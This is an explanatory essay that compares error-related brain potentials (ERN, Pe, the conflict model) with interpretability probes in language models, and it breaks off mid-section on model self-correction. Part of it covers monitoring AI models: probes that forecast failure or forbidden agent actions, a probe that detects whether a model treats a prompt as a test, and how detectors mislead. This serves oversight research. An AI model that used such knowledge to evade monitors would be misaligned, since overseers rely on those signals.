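# Lessons from error-related brain signals for detecting an AI about to change course

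## Events, averages and internal signals in brains and language models

An event-related signal is a change in a system's internal activity that recurs at a consistent time before or after some event. Neuroscientists have recorded such signals from the human scalp since the 1930s, while volunteers watch, decide, press keys and make mistakes. More recently, researchers in interpretability, the study of the inner workings of neural networks, have started looking for similar signals in large language models, the systems behind chatbots and AI agents, largely for practical reasons. A model can get an answer wrong, drop one line of reasoning for another or, when it works as an agent with access to files and websites, do something its operator has forbidden. If a signal inside the model appeared before the change was visible in its text or actions, a developer could stop the run, or at least examine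 it more closely.

Signals of roughly this sort exist. *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task* (2026) lists earlier work in which researchers trained small classifiers on a model's internal states to predict whether it would refuse a request or make something up. In models that reason at length before answering, such classifiers have also decoded the final answer well before it appeared in the text. How useful these results are for monitoring a model depends on which of three things the signal is.

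An error signal appears after a mistake. The best-known human example is the error-related negativity (ERN), a dip in voltage over the front and middle of the scalp that peaks within about 100 milliseconds after a wrong key press. This is too late to prevent the error, but perhaps early enough to help correct it. A forecast appears in the moments before a particular change and is absent from comparable moments when no change follows. A state signal marks a condition in which changes are more likely, such as tiredness in a person or a very hard question put to a model, but it doesn't indicate whether or when a change will come.

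These are easy to mix up in practice. Suppose a classifier separates the runs in which a model fails from the runs in which it succeeds. It might do so purely by picking up how hard the prompt was. Its score would then be as high a thousand tokens before the failure as ten tokens before, and nobody could use it to time an intervention, even if its makers described it as forecasting failure. Checking whether the score rises as the event approaches, and comparing it with matched moments in uneventful runs, would expose this. Error signals invite a different confusion. If a researcher marks the event at the point where the model writes a correction, and the reasoning went wrong two sentences earlier, then a reaction to the error will look like a forecast of the correction. (In a sense it is both, but the lead time is to the correction and not to the mistake.)

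### How averaging produces an event-related potential

In 1929 Hans Berger reported that an electrode on the scalp can record the brain's electrical activity. Many physiologists thought the slow waves were an artefact until other laboratories confirmed them a few years later. The continuous recording, called an electroencephalogram (EEG), mixes signals from hundreds of sources, which usually hide the response to any single event. The event-related potential (ERP) is the scalp voltage around an event, averaged across repetitions of that event.

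In *An Introduction to Event-Related Potentials and Their Neural Origins*, the psychologist Steven Luck describes a simple experiment that produces an event-related potential. Volunteers watched a stream of letters, 80 percent of them X and 20 percent O, and pressed one button for X and another for O. Each letter stayed on the screen for 100 milliseconds, followed by a 1,400-millisecond blank. Electrodes in a cap recorded the EEG, and each time a letter appeared, the computer showing the letters sent a marker code to the computer storing the recording. The researchers cut out the stretch of EEG around each marker, lined the stretches up on the markers and averaged them point by point, separately for X and O. For instance, the value at 24 milliseconds in the X waveform is the mean of the voltages 24 milliseconds after each X. The averaging produced two clean waveforms. The P3, a positive wave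 that typically peaks 300 milliseconds or more after the stimulus, was much larger in the waveform for the rare Os.

This procedure is event-locked averaging, and the event can be the volunteer's own action as well as something the experimenter does. ERP Info's *Chapter 2 Lecture Notes*, from a training site for ERP researchers, compare the usual stimulus-locked average with a response-locked one, in which time zero is the key press. Research on errors relies on response-locked averages because the error is the key press itself.

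Before averaging, researchers also have to correct the baseline. Skin potentials and other sources outside the brain add a slowly drifting offset to the EEG, which can be much larger than the signal. An example in ERP Info's *Chapter 6 Lecture Notes* has an offset of 115 microvolts, while an ERP effect may be two or three. To remove the offset, researchers usually take the mean voltage in a short window before the event, often 200 milliseconds, and subtract it from every point in the stretch.

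Averaging over trials reduces the noise but keeps the signal. The voltage on trial $k$, at time $t$ from the event, can be written as $x_k(t) = s(t) + n_k(t)$, where the signal $s$ is the same on every trial and the noise $n_k$ is random, with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$. The average over $N$ independent trials is then $s(t)$ plus noise with standard deviation $\sigma/\sqrt{N}$. If the signal is 2 microvolts and the noise is 20, the noise hides the signal in a single trial. Averaging 100 trials reduces the noise to 2 microvolts, 400 trials reduce it to 1, and 1,600 reduce it to 0.5. According to Luck, averaging usually requires 50, 100 or even 1,000 trials per person in each condition, compared with 20 or 30 for an ordinary reaction-time experiment. *Temporal Stability of Neural Markers of Motivated and Voluntary Attention* cut its data from 300 trials per condition to 200 and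 then 100, and at 100 every component it studied became substantially less consistent.

Averaging shrinks only noise that has no fixed relation to the event. *Intraoperative somatosensory evoked potential (SEP) monitoring*, a professional statement on recording nerve responses during surgery, notes that averaging does not remove non-random interference from imaging equipment and implanted devices. Likewise, if a volunteer blinks whenever she presses a key, the blink stays in the average at full size.

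### What the average leaves out

The formula assumes that the brain does the same thing at the same moment on every trial, and the average misleads when it doesn't. ERP Info gives the example of a burst of rhythmic activity that follows every stimulus but peaks at different times on different trials. The peaks and troughs cancel, so the burst disappears from the average. When people's responses peak at different times, the average across people has a smaller peak than most of the individuals do. Sudden steps that happen at different times on different trials can average into a smooth ramp that occurs on no single trial.

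In *Averaging is a convenient fiction of neuroscience*, published in The Transmitter, Mark Humphries argues that a neuron never receives an average over trials, only the spikes arriving at that moment. Neuroscientists also do not know whether the total activity of a population at one moment resembles the curve they get by averaging. Anyone monitoring an AI model is in a similar position to the neuron, because they have to make a decision from a single run.

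Timing matters most for a forecast, but it is less reliable than the smooth curves suggest. Researchers routinely filter out fast fluctuations, and ERP Info shows that this makes a wave appear to start earlier than it did. A filter that removes slow drifts can add artificial peaks before and after a real one. Random noise in the baseline window shifts the whole waveform, as does activity left over from the previous event. An effect that begins at time zero and lasts for hundreds of milliseconds is a warning sign of such a baseline shift.

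### What researchers record in a language model

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It writes one token at a time and adds each new token to the input for the next. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) describes Gaperon, a model with a fairly typical design. For each token, Gaperon carries a vector of 4,096 numbers, called the residual stream, through 32 layers. Each layer has an attention step, which brings in information from earlier tokens, followed by a feed-forward step, and adds the results of both to the vector. After the last layer, the model uses the latest token's vector to compute a score for every possible next token. Saving the residual stream after each layer therefore gives 32 × 4,096, or 131,072, numbers per token. Researchers often read the residual stream at the last token of a prompt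 because only that position has access to the whole prompt.

A probe is a small classifier that learns to detect a property, or predict a coming event, from these activations without changing the model. The survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) reports that probes are most commonly applied to the residual stream. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes a very simple probe built from 16 pairs of prompts, each pair setting the same task once as if in real use and once as if in a test. The researchers subtracted the test activations from the real-use activations, averaged the 16 differences and scaled the result to length one to get a direction in the model's activation space. A new prompt's score is how far its activations lie along that direction.

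The usual measure of a probe's performance is the AUROC, the chance that it scores a random positive case above a random negative one; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Suppose a probe for failure gives two failed runs scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and two successful runs scores of 0.6 and 0.2. The failed run scores higher in three of the four possible pairs of a failed and a successful run, so the AUROC is 0.75.

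*LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) reports a real probe with about that score. The study recorded activations from GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, before it began to answer, and used them to predict whether the majority answer from five attempts would be correct. With the model on its high reasoning setting, a linear probe scored 0.64 and a small neural network scored 0.76. A low score for a simple probe therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the information is missing, although the neural network did worse at predicting the success rate. Both probes detect a state signal, which shows that failure is more likely but not where in the reasoning it will occur.

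AUROC also does not account for the base rate, which is how often the event occurs in ordinary use. A detector might catch 90 percent of bad runs and raise a false alarm on 5 percent of good ones. If one run in a thousand is bad, 10,000 runs will produce 9 correct alarms and about 500 false ones.

A probe can find only what its maker chose to look for, but a sparse autoencoder doesn't require that choice in advance. It is a second network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a large set of directions, using only a few at a time. Each direction is called a latent, and researchers usually have another model label it. They can also intervene in the model by steering, which adds a chosen direction to the activations while the model generates text, or by ablation, which sets a component to zero to see what depends on it.

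### Exact readings and old inference problems

Scalp recordings and residual stream activations are very different kinds of measurement. An ERP is the summed voltage of thousands or millions of neurons that are active together and point the same way, and the skull blurs it. Infinitely many arrangements of sources inside the head could produce any given pattern on the scalp, as Hermann von Helmholtz already knew in 1853. Luck therefore describes the method's spatial resolution as undefined. Its strength is timing, which it measures to within about a millisecond. A model's activations are exact numbers from a known layer and token. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) describe this degree of access and control as "simply not possible in biological systems".

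Being able to repeat a run may be the bigger advantage. ERN researchers cannot control how many mistakes their volunteers make, and *Updating the relationship of the Ne/ERN to task-related behavior* notes that hundreds of trials may yield only a small number of errors. With a model, a researcher can continue a run from any token a hundred times and count how often the event follows, which is impossible with a person. The counts can also serve as training data. *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task* describes a forecaster that learns to estimate such frequencies from a single run.

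Even though a language model's activations can be recorded exactly, researchers must still choose what to measure. In *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026), probes for harmful chemistry requests did 7 to 12 percent better, on a logarithmic version of AUROC, when they read the outputs of attention and feed-forward steps instead of the residual stream that most studies use. The probes in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) estimate whether an answer will be correct from the text before it, using the mean of the activations over all the tokens they cover. Averaging over tokens is sensible for judging an answer, but it loses the timing of any change. Event-locked averages keep the timing, but if a model tends to start a new line just before it changes course, they will also include the line break's effect on the activations,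 just as averaged brain recordings can include a blink before a key press.

A signal can also be real in an average and useless on a single run. The earlier effect of 2 microvolts in noise of 20 stands out in an average of 1,600 trials, but a detector that used that one voltage on one trial would have an AUROC of about 0.53, assuming bell-shaped noise. Detectors can do better by combining many electrodes and time points or, in a model, many thousands of numbers. Still, an averaged curve is not evidence of a usable alarm until someone has scored the signal on individual runs.

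Two position papers argue that neuroscientists have already faced many of the difficulties in interpretability research. In *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience*, Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024) object to treating the discovery of a component that affects a behaviour as an explanation of that behaviour. In work on factual recall, for example, researchers had located layers that carry facts, but editing those layers did not reliably change the facts as expected. Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues recommend severe tests, which would probably expose a hypothesis if it were false. A severe test of a supposed warning signal would check how likely the method is to find nothing when there is no such signal, for example by running it on an untrained model.

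*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes information that a researcher can decode from information that the system uses. Experimenters can decode the category of a seen object from much of the human visual system, but only some of those representations predict how people categorise it. Language models also encode grammatical properties that their task does not require. Interventions help to identify what a system uses, but their results can mislead. Silencing one brain region in a zebra finch stops its song at once, whereas the song recovers after permanent damage to the same region. When researchers ablate attention heads in a language model, later components partly compensate for the loss. A small effect from ablation is therefore weak evidence that a component does little. Hu and colleagues add that individual latents can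 differ between autoencoders trained separately on the same activations, which is a problem for any alarm that depends on a single latent.

Both papers argue by analogy between brains and models, but the analogy holds only in part. Unknown signal sources and scarce trials are mostly not problems in a model. Reverse inference, the step from "this is active" to "this process is under way", is no safer with exact measurements than with blurred ones. Probes can still be useful as alarms, though, because an alarm doesn't need to explain what sets it off. A probe that detects only a correlate of trouble can give warning for as long as the correlation lasts, but it is hard to know when the correlation has ended. A test on held-out prompts from the same collection won't reveal this, because the correlate and the trouble still occur together there.

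## The error-related negativity after a wrong key press

The error-related negativity is one of the most reliable signals in scalp recordings, but researchers disagree more about the process that produces it than about how people behave after a mistake. *The Neural Basis of Error Detection* (Yeung, Botvinick and Cohen, 2004) reviews experiments by the psychologist Patrick Rabbitt in which volunteers made fast choices between keys. Young adults who had a second to report each error reported 79 percent of them, taking about 700 milliseconds to do so. Correcting an error by pressing the right key took only about 250 milliseconds, and some corrections came within 20 milliseconds, too soon for the person to have noticed the mistake and prepared a new movement. Rabbitt proposed that people keep processing the stimulus after the finger has started to move, and that this may trigger the correct response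 before they detect the error.

### The flanker task and the first recordings

Most ERN experiments use a version of the flanker task, which Barbara and Charles Eriksen introduced in 1974. A volunteer presses one key if the central letter is H and another if it is S, and tries to ignore the letters on either side. In a congruent display such as HHHHH, the outer letters are assigned to the same key as the central one. In an incongruent display such as SSHSS, they are assigned to the other key, and people respond more slowly and make more errors.

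Yeung and colleagues tested 16 students on the task, using arrows instead of letters. Each display lasted 100 milliseconds, and each student completed 12 blocks of 68 trials. They needed plenty of errors, so between blocks they encouraged anyone with an error rate below 8 percent to go faster and told anyone above 16 percent to take more care. The students made errors on 18.7 percent of incongruent trials and 2.1 percent of congruent ones. Wrong presses came an average of 313 milliseconds after the display, compared with 386 for correct presses.

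Modern research on the signal began in Dortmund with a report by Falkenstein, Hohnsbein and colleagues, *Effects of errors in choice reaction tasks on the ERP* (1990). Holroyd et al. (2004) point out that a similar wave appears in several papers from the 1980s, but the Dortmund report drew other laboratories to the topic. The group's next paper, *Effects of crossmodal divided attention on late ERP components* (1991), describes a task in which volunteers chose a left-hand or right-hand response to something they saw or heard. The group subtracted the average signal for correct trials from the average for errors. This left a large negative wave over the front and middle of the scalp, which they called the NE, followed by a slow wave further back.

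William Gehring and colleagues in the United States found the same negativity and named it the ERN. Their 1993 paper, *A Neural System for Error Detection and Compensation*, reports that the signal was larger when volunteers tried to be accurate than when they tried to be fast. It was also related to the volunteers' attempts to make up for the error, so Gehring's group linked it to compensation as well as detection.

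In the arrow experiment, the ERN began just before the key press and peaked 56 milliseconds after it. The ERN is large for an event-related potential. *Error‐Related Brain Activity Indicates Immediate Auto‐Cancellation of Action Slips*, by Pfister, Foerster and colleagues (2025), reports a difference of about 10 microvolts between errors and correct responses in the part of the signal tied to the start of the press.

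The early start intrigued the first investigators, because it seemed that the brain had registered the error before the person had committed it. But a key closes some time after the muscles begin to pull. Holroyd and Coles (2002), in *The Neural Basis of Human Error Processing*, place the start of the ERN at the start of muscle activity in the responding hand, and its peak roughly 80 milliseconds later. The signal has a small lead over the key and none over the wrong movement. (Some studies do report slower changes seconds before an error, but those are a different phenomenon.)

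### The error positivity and awareness of the error

A slower positive wave, called the error positivity or Pe, follows the ERN. It is strongest over the top and back of the head and typically peaks between 200 and 600 milliseconds after the response. The Pe is much more closely linked than the ERN to whether the person knows about the mistake.

Luu, Flaisch and Tucker (2000), in *Medial frontal cortex in action monitoring*, stated that the ERN occurs only when people are aware of their errors. A year later, Sander Nieuwenhuis and colleagues published evidence against this. Their volunteers had to look away from a target and report whenever they had looked the wrong way. The error positivity (Pe) was larger for errors they reported than for errors they missed, but the ERN was the same size for both. Later studies have repeatedly confirmed the Pe result. *Neural and behavioral traces of error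 awareness* (2020) notes that results for the ERN have been mixed.

The error-related negativity (ERN) and awareness of an error can each occur without the other. *Impaired rapid error monitoring but intact error signaling* (2015) reports that people with lesions in the rostral anterior cingulate cortex, on the inner surface of the frontal lobes, could still signal their errors although their rapid error monitoring was impaired. *Error Awareness Can Occur in the Absence of an Error‐Related Negativity* (2025) reports awareness of errors that produced no ERN.

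Some of the disagreement may come from the choice of measure. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2020), in *Error-related negativity and error awareness in a Go/No-go task*, found no significant difference in the ERN, an averaged voltage, between errors that people noticed and errors they missed. But in the same recordings, the rhythm at 4 to 8 cycles per second was stronger for the noticed errors.

The review *Understanding neural signals of post-decisional performance monitoring* (2021) proposes that the Pe tracks growing evidence that the last choice was wrong. On this view, the brain keeps collecting evidence after the response, and the person reports an error once the evidence reaches a threshold. The best support comes from an experiment by Peter Murphy and colleagues, who asked volunteers to press a second button as soon as they realised they had made a mistake. The Pe rose steeply when people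 noticed quickly and gradually when they noticed slowly. In both cases it reached about the same height and peaked close to the time of the second press. The Pe therefore builds after the mistake but before the person reports it. In another study, volunteers with an incentive to report only errors they were sure of had a larger Pe on the errors they reported, as a higher threshold would predict. The Pe can also vary with degrees of confidence, and is largest when people are certain they were wrong.

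### Conflict between two responses

Brain scans in the late 1990s complicated the idea that the ERN comes from an error detector. The ERN's most likely source was estimated to be the anterior cingulate cortex, which was active after errors but also on correct trials. In 1999, Matthew Botvinick and colleagues found that this activity on correct trials was greater for incongruent displays than for congruent ones. They suggested that the region responds to conflict, the simultaneous activation of two incompatible responses. Botvinick, Yeung, Jonathan Cohen and others then examined whether conflict could also explain the ERN.

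Their model is a small neural network that performs the flanker task. It has input units for the letters in each position, attention units that favour the central position, and two response units, one for each key. Units in different layers excite each other and units in the same layer inhibit each other. The network makes a response when one of the response units passes a threshold. Conflict is then

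$$\text{Conflict} = -\sum_i \sum_j a_i\, a_j\, w_{ij},$$

where $a_i$ and $a_j$ are the activations of the response units and $w_{ij}$ is the weight of the connection between them. The weight is negative because the units inhibit each other, so the minus sign makes conflict positive. With only two response units, the sum comes down to the product of their activations times a constant. A unit with negative activation sends out nothing, so conflict never falls below zero.

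Leaving out the constant, activations of 0.6 and 0.5 give a conflict of 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30. Activations of 0.9 and 0.05 give 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045, less than a sixth as much, even though one response is now far more active than either was before. Conflict is high only when both are active together. (These numbers are for illustration. In the simulations a response unit has to reach only 0.18 to trigger a key press, and the constant is 6 in the version that Pfister and colleagues use, which multiplies every value equally.)

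Suppose the display is SSHSS. The flankers partly activate the unit for S while the target activates the unit for H. On most trials, both units are active for a while before attention to the centre lets H win. H then suppresses S, so little conflict is left after the response. On some trials, random noise pushes S over the threshold before the network has processed the target properly. The target keeps activating H while S is still active, so conflict becomes large after the wrong response. The network corrected 63 percent of its errors by then making the correct response, without any component that checks for errors.

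Each network cycle represents 16 milliseconds. The difference in conflict between error and correct trials peaked five cycles, or 80 milliseconds, after the response. The model's response corresponds to the start of muscle activity, so this peak agrees with the timing that Holroyd and Coles give for the real ERN.

The model also explains why a wave like the ERN usually doesn't follow correct responses to incongruent displays. Critics had raised this absence as an objection to the idea that the ERN reflects conflict, and it had seemed serious. According to the model, conflict on correct trials should come before the response. Yeung and colleagues identified it with the N2, which Dumsky's *Unraveling Early Error Processing* describes as a negative wave that emerges 200 to 300 milliseconds after the stimulus.

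The arrow experiment tested this prediction. On correct trials, the N2, measured as the difference between responses to incongruent and congruent displays, peaked 88 milliseconds before the key press. The ERN peaked 56 milliseconds after a wrong press, an interval of 144 milliseconds. The simulated interval was nine cycles, also 144 milliseconds, and the researchers had not adjusted the model to fit it. The two waves had similar distributions over the scalp, and a single source in the medial frontal cortex could account for most of each. The real ERN was about twice as large as the N2, but the model did not reproduce this difference. Both simulated waves also lasted too long.

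Some researchers doubt that the N2 and the ERN have a common source. *ERP components in Go/Nogo tasks and their relation to inhibition* found that the two waves had different scalp distributions in a task where volunteers had to withhold their response to some stimuli, and concluded that different mechanisms produce them.

The order of events in the model makes errors hard to forecast from conflict. A burst of conflict before a response occurs when the correct response is overcoming the wrong one. On a typical error, the wrong response gets through early, before the right one is active enough to compete with it. Luu and colleagues found the same pattern in a task with a deadline, with evidence of conflict before responses that came too late but not before wrong responses. Conflict can still indicate a state in which errors are more likely, since incongruent displays cause both more conflict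 and more errors, but it doesn't identify which of those trials will go wrong.

Conflict after the response is much more useful, and Yeung and colleagues calculated how well it could detect errors. At one setting, the detector caught 75 percent of the model's errors and raised a false alarm on 4.5 percent of its correct responses. In 1,000 trials with 90 errors, that meant 68 correct alarms and 41 false ones, so only 62 percent of alarms were correct. The false alarms came from conflict that had not fully faded when the network responded. Ignoring the first six cycles after the response, about 96 milliseconds, removed most of them. With that delay, and with the network set for accuracy, the detector caught 95 percent of errors and fewer than 3 percent of its alarms were false. Rabbitt's volunteers caught between 80 and 95 percent of their errors when they had enough time, and 7 to 9 percent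 of their error reports were false alarms.

### Rival explanations of the ERN

The oldest explanation of the ERN is that the brain compares the response it made with the one it intended, and the ERN reflects a mismatch. *The Error-Related Negativity, Self-Monitoring, and Consciousness* (2018) gives a recent version, in which the anterior cingulate compares an unconscious representation of the ongoing action with a conscious representation of the intended one. The comparison and conflict explanations are hard to tell apart because both depend on the correct response becoming active after the wrong one. They differ on whether the brain evaluates the mismatch as an error.

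Michael Coles and colleagues tried to test whether conflict between responses explains the error-related negativity (ERN) by recording muscle activity in both hands. They measured conflict on each trial by multiplying the peak activity of one hand by the peak of the other, then picked correct and error trials with equal scores. The ERN was still larger on the errors, but this is weaker evidence against conflict than it seems, because the two hands may have peaked at different times. If the wrong hand peaks and relaxes before the correct hand moves, the product of the peaks is high even though the two responses never overlapped. Yeung and colleagues applied the same matching procedure to trials simulated by a network in which conflict was the only signal, and they also found a larger ERN on errors. A fair test would multiply the activity of the two hands at each moment in the period after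 the response.

Holroyd and Coles took a different approach, based on reinforcement learning. Neurons that release the chemical dopamine fire more when events turn out better than expected and less when they turn out worse. Holroyd and Coles proposed that a drop in dopamine reaches the anterior cingulate when a person makes an error, produces the ERN there, and trains the region to choose better. In simplified form, the signal is

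$$\delta = \text{value of the outcome} - \text{value expected}.$$

If a correct response is worth 1 and an error 0, an error produces a signal of −0.95 in a person who expects to be right 95 percent of the time, and −0.30 in someone who expects to be right only 30 percent of the time. This matches the results of an experiment in which one target letter appeared on 80 percent of trials and the other on 20 percent. On trials with incongruent flankers, volunteers made errors nearly 70 percent of the time when the target was the rare letter, and the ERN was small. When the target was the common letter, they made errors less than 5 percent of the time, and the ERN was large.

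The conflict model also reproduces this pattern, although nothing in it represents expectations. Yeung and colleagues made the model more sensitive to the common letter and its response. After an error on a common target, the correct response quickly became active and caused a lot of conflict. The result therefore doesn't show which of the two theories is right.

Evidence from feedback supports Holroyd and Coles's theory more strongly. In one experiment, volunteers pressed a button when they thought a second had passed, and learned only afterwards whether they had been close enough. Feedback that they had missed produced a negative wave similar to the ERN, when responses were no longer competing. Yeung and colleagues restricted their account to the wave that directly follows a response, so this result limits their theory's scope but doesn't refute it. It remains unclear whether the two waves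 share a mechanism.

Pfister and colleagues tested the newer idea that part of the ERN comes from stopping the wrong movement. They recorded both when a key was pressed and when it was released, whereas nearly all earlier experiments recorded only the press. Volunteers had up to 600 milliseconds to classify a letter in the middle of a grid, and 30 of them provided usable data. They pressed the wrong key on 10.3 percent of trials and held it for 120 milliseconds on average, compared with 142 for correct presses. Pfister and colleagues interpret the shorter presses as cancelled movements. When they divided each person's errors into short and long presses, the ERN was −4.18 microvolts and peaked at 52 milliseconds for the short ones, compared with −1.16 microvolts and 75 milliseconds for the long ones.

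They then used the variation in how long people held the key to separate activity tied to the press from activity tied to the release, assigning any ambiguous signal to the press. Errors still differed from correct responses by 1.51 microvolts in the release activity, compared with 10.16 microvolts in the press activity. A version of the conflict model produced an ERN-like signal at the press but nothing systematic at the release.

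This is good evidence that conflict does not fully explain the ERN. In the abstract, Pfister and colleagues make the stronger claim that the ERN reflects immediate cancellation. But most of the signal was tied to the start of the movement, and they agree that existing theories explain that part well. The comparison of short and long presses also used only about 19 errors per person in each group. Nobody manipulated the cancellation directly, so a stronger error signal might cause a faster release, or an early correction might cause both.

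### Conflict or time on task

Another dispute is about brain scans. In 2011 Jack Grinband and colleagues argued that activity in the dorsal medial frontal cortex reflects how long a person spends on a trial rather than conflict. People take longer over incongruent displays, and activity in the region can increase with time even when there is no decision to make. After accounting for response time, Grinband's group found that the region was not sensitive to conflict. Yeung, Cohen and Botvinick replied the same year that the critics had misinterpreted the theory and made mistakes in modelling it.

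Conflict slows responses. In the conflict model, a slow response to a congruent display is slow because noise has activated the wrong response, so it involves nearly as much conflict as a slow response to an incongruent display. Comparing trials with equal response times therefore removes much of the difference in conflict as well as the difference in time.

The earlier arrow experiment had already shown that the effects of conflict and response time are hard to separate. The N2 measured 8.0 microvolts on slow correct trials and 4.8 on fast ones. Within groups of trials with similar response times, it was 6.9 for incongruent displays and 5.1 for congruent ones. If only response time mattered, this 1.8-microvolt difference should be close to zero. It is modest evidence for conflict, because each group covered a range of 50 milliseconds and the incongruent trials may have been slower within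 that range.

The ERN itself is harder to explain by time on task, since wrong presses are faster than correct ones. A brain scan can't make use of this difference because it measures slow changes in blood oxygen, which merge activity before a key press with activity after it. Time on task could also confound any signal that builds up while a language model works on a problem, because hard problems also produce long answers.

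### Overlapping components

Each trial in these experiments has two events close together, the display and the key press, and each has its own brain activity. A stimulus-locked average aligns trials to the display, so activity tied to the key press falls at a different time on each trial and blurs. A response-locked average aligns trials to the key press, so activity tied to the display blurs instead. In 1991, the Dortmund group found that both of their error components appeared larger in the response-locked averages, which suggested that those components were tied to the key press.

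The other event's activity remains in the average after smearing, and it can appear at a misleading time. The N2 in the arrow experiment peaked 344 milliseconds after the display. Students took 421 milliseconds on average to respond correctly to incongruent displays and 313 milliseconds to make an error. A wave that always peaked at 344 milliseconds would come 77 milliseconds before the average correct response and 31 milliseconds after the average error. In a response-locked average, it would look like conflict before correct responses and an ERN after wrong ones, only because errors are faster.

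Several findings make it unlikely that the N2 explains the whole ERN. The N2 was weakest on the fastest trials, where most errors occur, yet the ERN was the larger of the two waves. The N2 also came later on slow trials, so it isn't a fixed reaction to the display. Yeung and colleagues also checked whether overlap with the P3, a large positive wave, had made the N2 appear to grow on slow trials. If it had, the effect should have been larger towards the back of the head, where the P3 is strongest, but it was larger at the front.

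The baseline can also contaminate the measurement. For their main measurement of the ERN, Yeung and colleagues subtracted the mean voltage over the 100 milliseconds before the response. On correct trials that window contains the N2. Subtracting this negative wave makes the voltages after it more positive, which exaggerates the difference between correct responses and errors. In a second analysis they took the baseline from 800 to 700 milliseconds before the response, and the ERN was still there.

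Response-locking caused another artefact in the simulations, where it was easier to catch because the researchers could see every unit. Conflict appeared to spike at the exact moment of an error, but only in the response-locked averages. Time zero was defined as the step when the wrong unit first crossed the threshold, so on every error trial that unit was below the threshold at all earlier steps and above it at time zero. Averaging trials aligned this way produces a sudden jump. The same artefact could appear when someone defines an event in a language model by a threshold on some internal quantity and then averages a related quantity around it.

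### Error neurons

Surgeons sometimes place electrodes deep in the brains of people with epilepsy to find where their seizures start, which lets researchers record single neurons while the patients do flanker-like tasks. *Neurophysiological mechanisms of error monitoring in human and non-human primates* (Fu, Sajad and colleagues, 2023) compares these recordings with similar ones from macaques. In both species, some neurons in the medial frontal cortex change their firing after an error, with the largest change about 100 milliseconds after the movement. The timing of this change follows the muscle contraction, and the change comes before any feedback, so the neurons can't simply be reacting to the sight of a bad result.

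Some error neurons fire more after errors and others fire less. Those that fire less made up 40 percent of the error neurons in the human pre-supplementary motor area and 26 percent in the middle cingulate cortex. Fu and colleagues use "middle cingulate" as a more precise name for part of what older papers call the anterior cingulate. Electrodes inside the brain also pick up a local version of the ERN, which peaks at about 100 milliseconds in the pre-supplementary motor area and 130 in the middle cingulate. When researchers recorded from the supplementary motor area and the cingulate together, the cingulate wave occurred only if the supplementary motor wave had come first. The ERN on the scalp is therefore probably a mixture of signals from at least two places, which is a problem for older estimates that fitted it with a single source.

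The size of the local ERN predicted the firing of error neurons but not of other neurons nearby. In macaques, this link held for error neurons in the upper layers of the cortex but not in the deep layers.

These recordings show that cells in the right place respond at the right time. They are weaker evidence about what the cells compute, because neurons driven by conflict after the response and neurons driven by a mismatch with the intended response would both fire about 100 milliseconds after a wrong press. Researchers have found neurons that signal conflict in humans who are still choosing a response, but not in macaques that had to cancel a planned movement.

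### Detecting error potentials on single trials

Engineers who build brain-machine interfaces need to recognise an error from a single trial, without averaging over many. An interface might move a cursor according to the user's brain activity, and it often makes mistakes. If it could detect the user's reaction to a mistake, it could undo the mistake. *Errare machinale est* (Chavarriaga, Sobolewski and Millán, 2014) reviews about a decade of such work. Most studies trained a simple classifier on the voltage at a few electrodes over the front and middle of the head, and reported accuracies were often between 70 and 80 percent. Many studies decoded reactions to a machine's mistakes. These reactions come later than the ERN because the user has to see the mistake first.

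Results for people's own key presses vary more widely. In a flanker task with seven volunteers, Lucas Parra and colleagues classified 91 percent of single trials correctly. They also corrected responses automatically during the task, which reduced the error rate for five of the seven. Another flanker study, with 16 people, correctly identified more than 87.5 percent of errors and more than 87.5 percent of correct responses. But when nine people typed numbers that a computer read out to them, a classifier caught 69 percent of the errors and mistook 48 percent of the correct keystrokes for errors. The typists had made mistakes on fewer than 4 percent of keystrokes, so the classifier had few examples of errors to learn from.

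Even a good detector raises mostly false alarms at realistic error rates. If it catches 87.5 percent of errors and wrongly flags 12.5 percent of correct responses, 1,000 key presses with 20 errors will produce about 18 correct alarms and 123 false ones. Accuracy alone is misleading here, because a detector that never raised an alarm would be right 98 percent of the time.

A classifier can also succeed for the wrong reason. If the cursor moves one way when the machine is right and the other way when it is wrong, the classifier may be detecting the user's eye movements rather than a brain response to the error. Errors are also usually rare, and rare events produce distinctive brain responses. To check whether rarity explained the signal, Chavarriaga, Millán and a colleague ran experiments in which the machine was wrong 40 or 50 percent of the time. The error potentials became smaller but did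 not disappear.

Whether a false alarm matters depends on what the machine does next. In one experiment, two people moved a cursor step by step by imagining movements, and the interface misread about 30 percent of their commands. A second classifier checked for an error potential after each step, with about 80 percent accuracy. Whenever it found one, the interface moved the cursor back, so after a false alarm the user had to repeat one step. With this correction, the share of wrong steps fell below 9 percent.

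## Language models that detect and correct their own mistakes

In a language model, the nearest equivalent of a wrong key press is a wrong answer it has already written. Models can sometimes spot such an answer when prompted to check it, and occasionally one stops partway through a bad answer and starts again without being prompted. Researchers have found activations that change around both kinds of correction. It is harder to tell whether those activations are part of the model monitoring its own processing or only reflect the text, because everything a model writes becomes part of its input.

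### Activations just after an answer

Self-checking is easier to study when the model is asked to do it. Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, put 7,227 trivia questions to Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. Gemma gave a short answer and rated its confidence on a ten-step scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain". In a second prompt, the researchers showed Gemma the question and its answer and asked whether the answer was correct, Y or N. In a third, they asked what it now believed the answer to be. Gemma always wrote the most probable token, so random sampling could not explain an improved answer.

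Accuracy rose from 75.5 percent to 79.2 percent. Gemma approved 98 percent of its right answers, but also 68 percent of its wrong ones. In 1,000 answers, it would catch roughly 78 errors, miss 167 and reject 15 right answers. Rabbitt's volunteers reported 79 percent of their errors, but noticing that a finger hit the wrong key is much easier than noticing a gap in one's knowledge.

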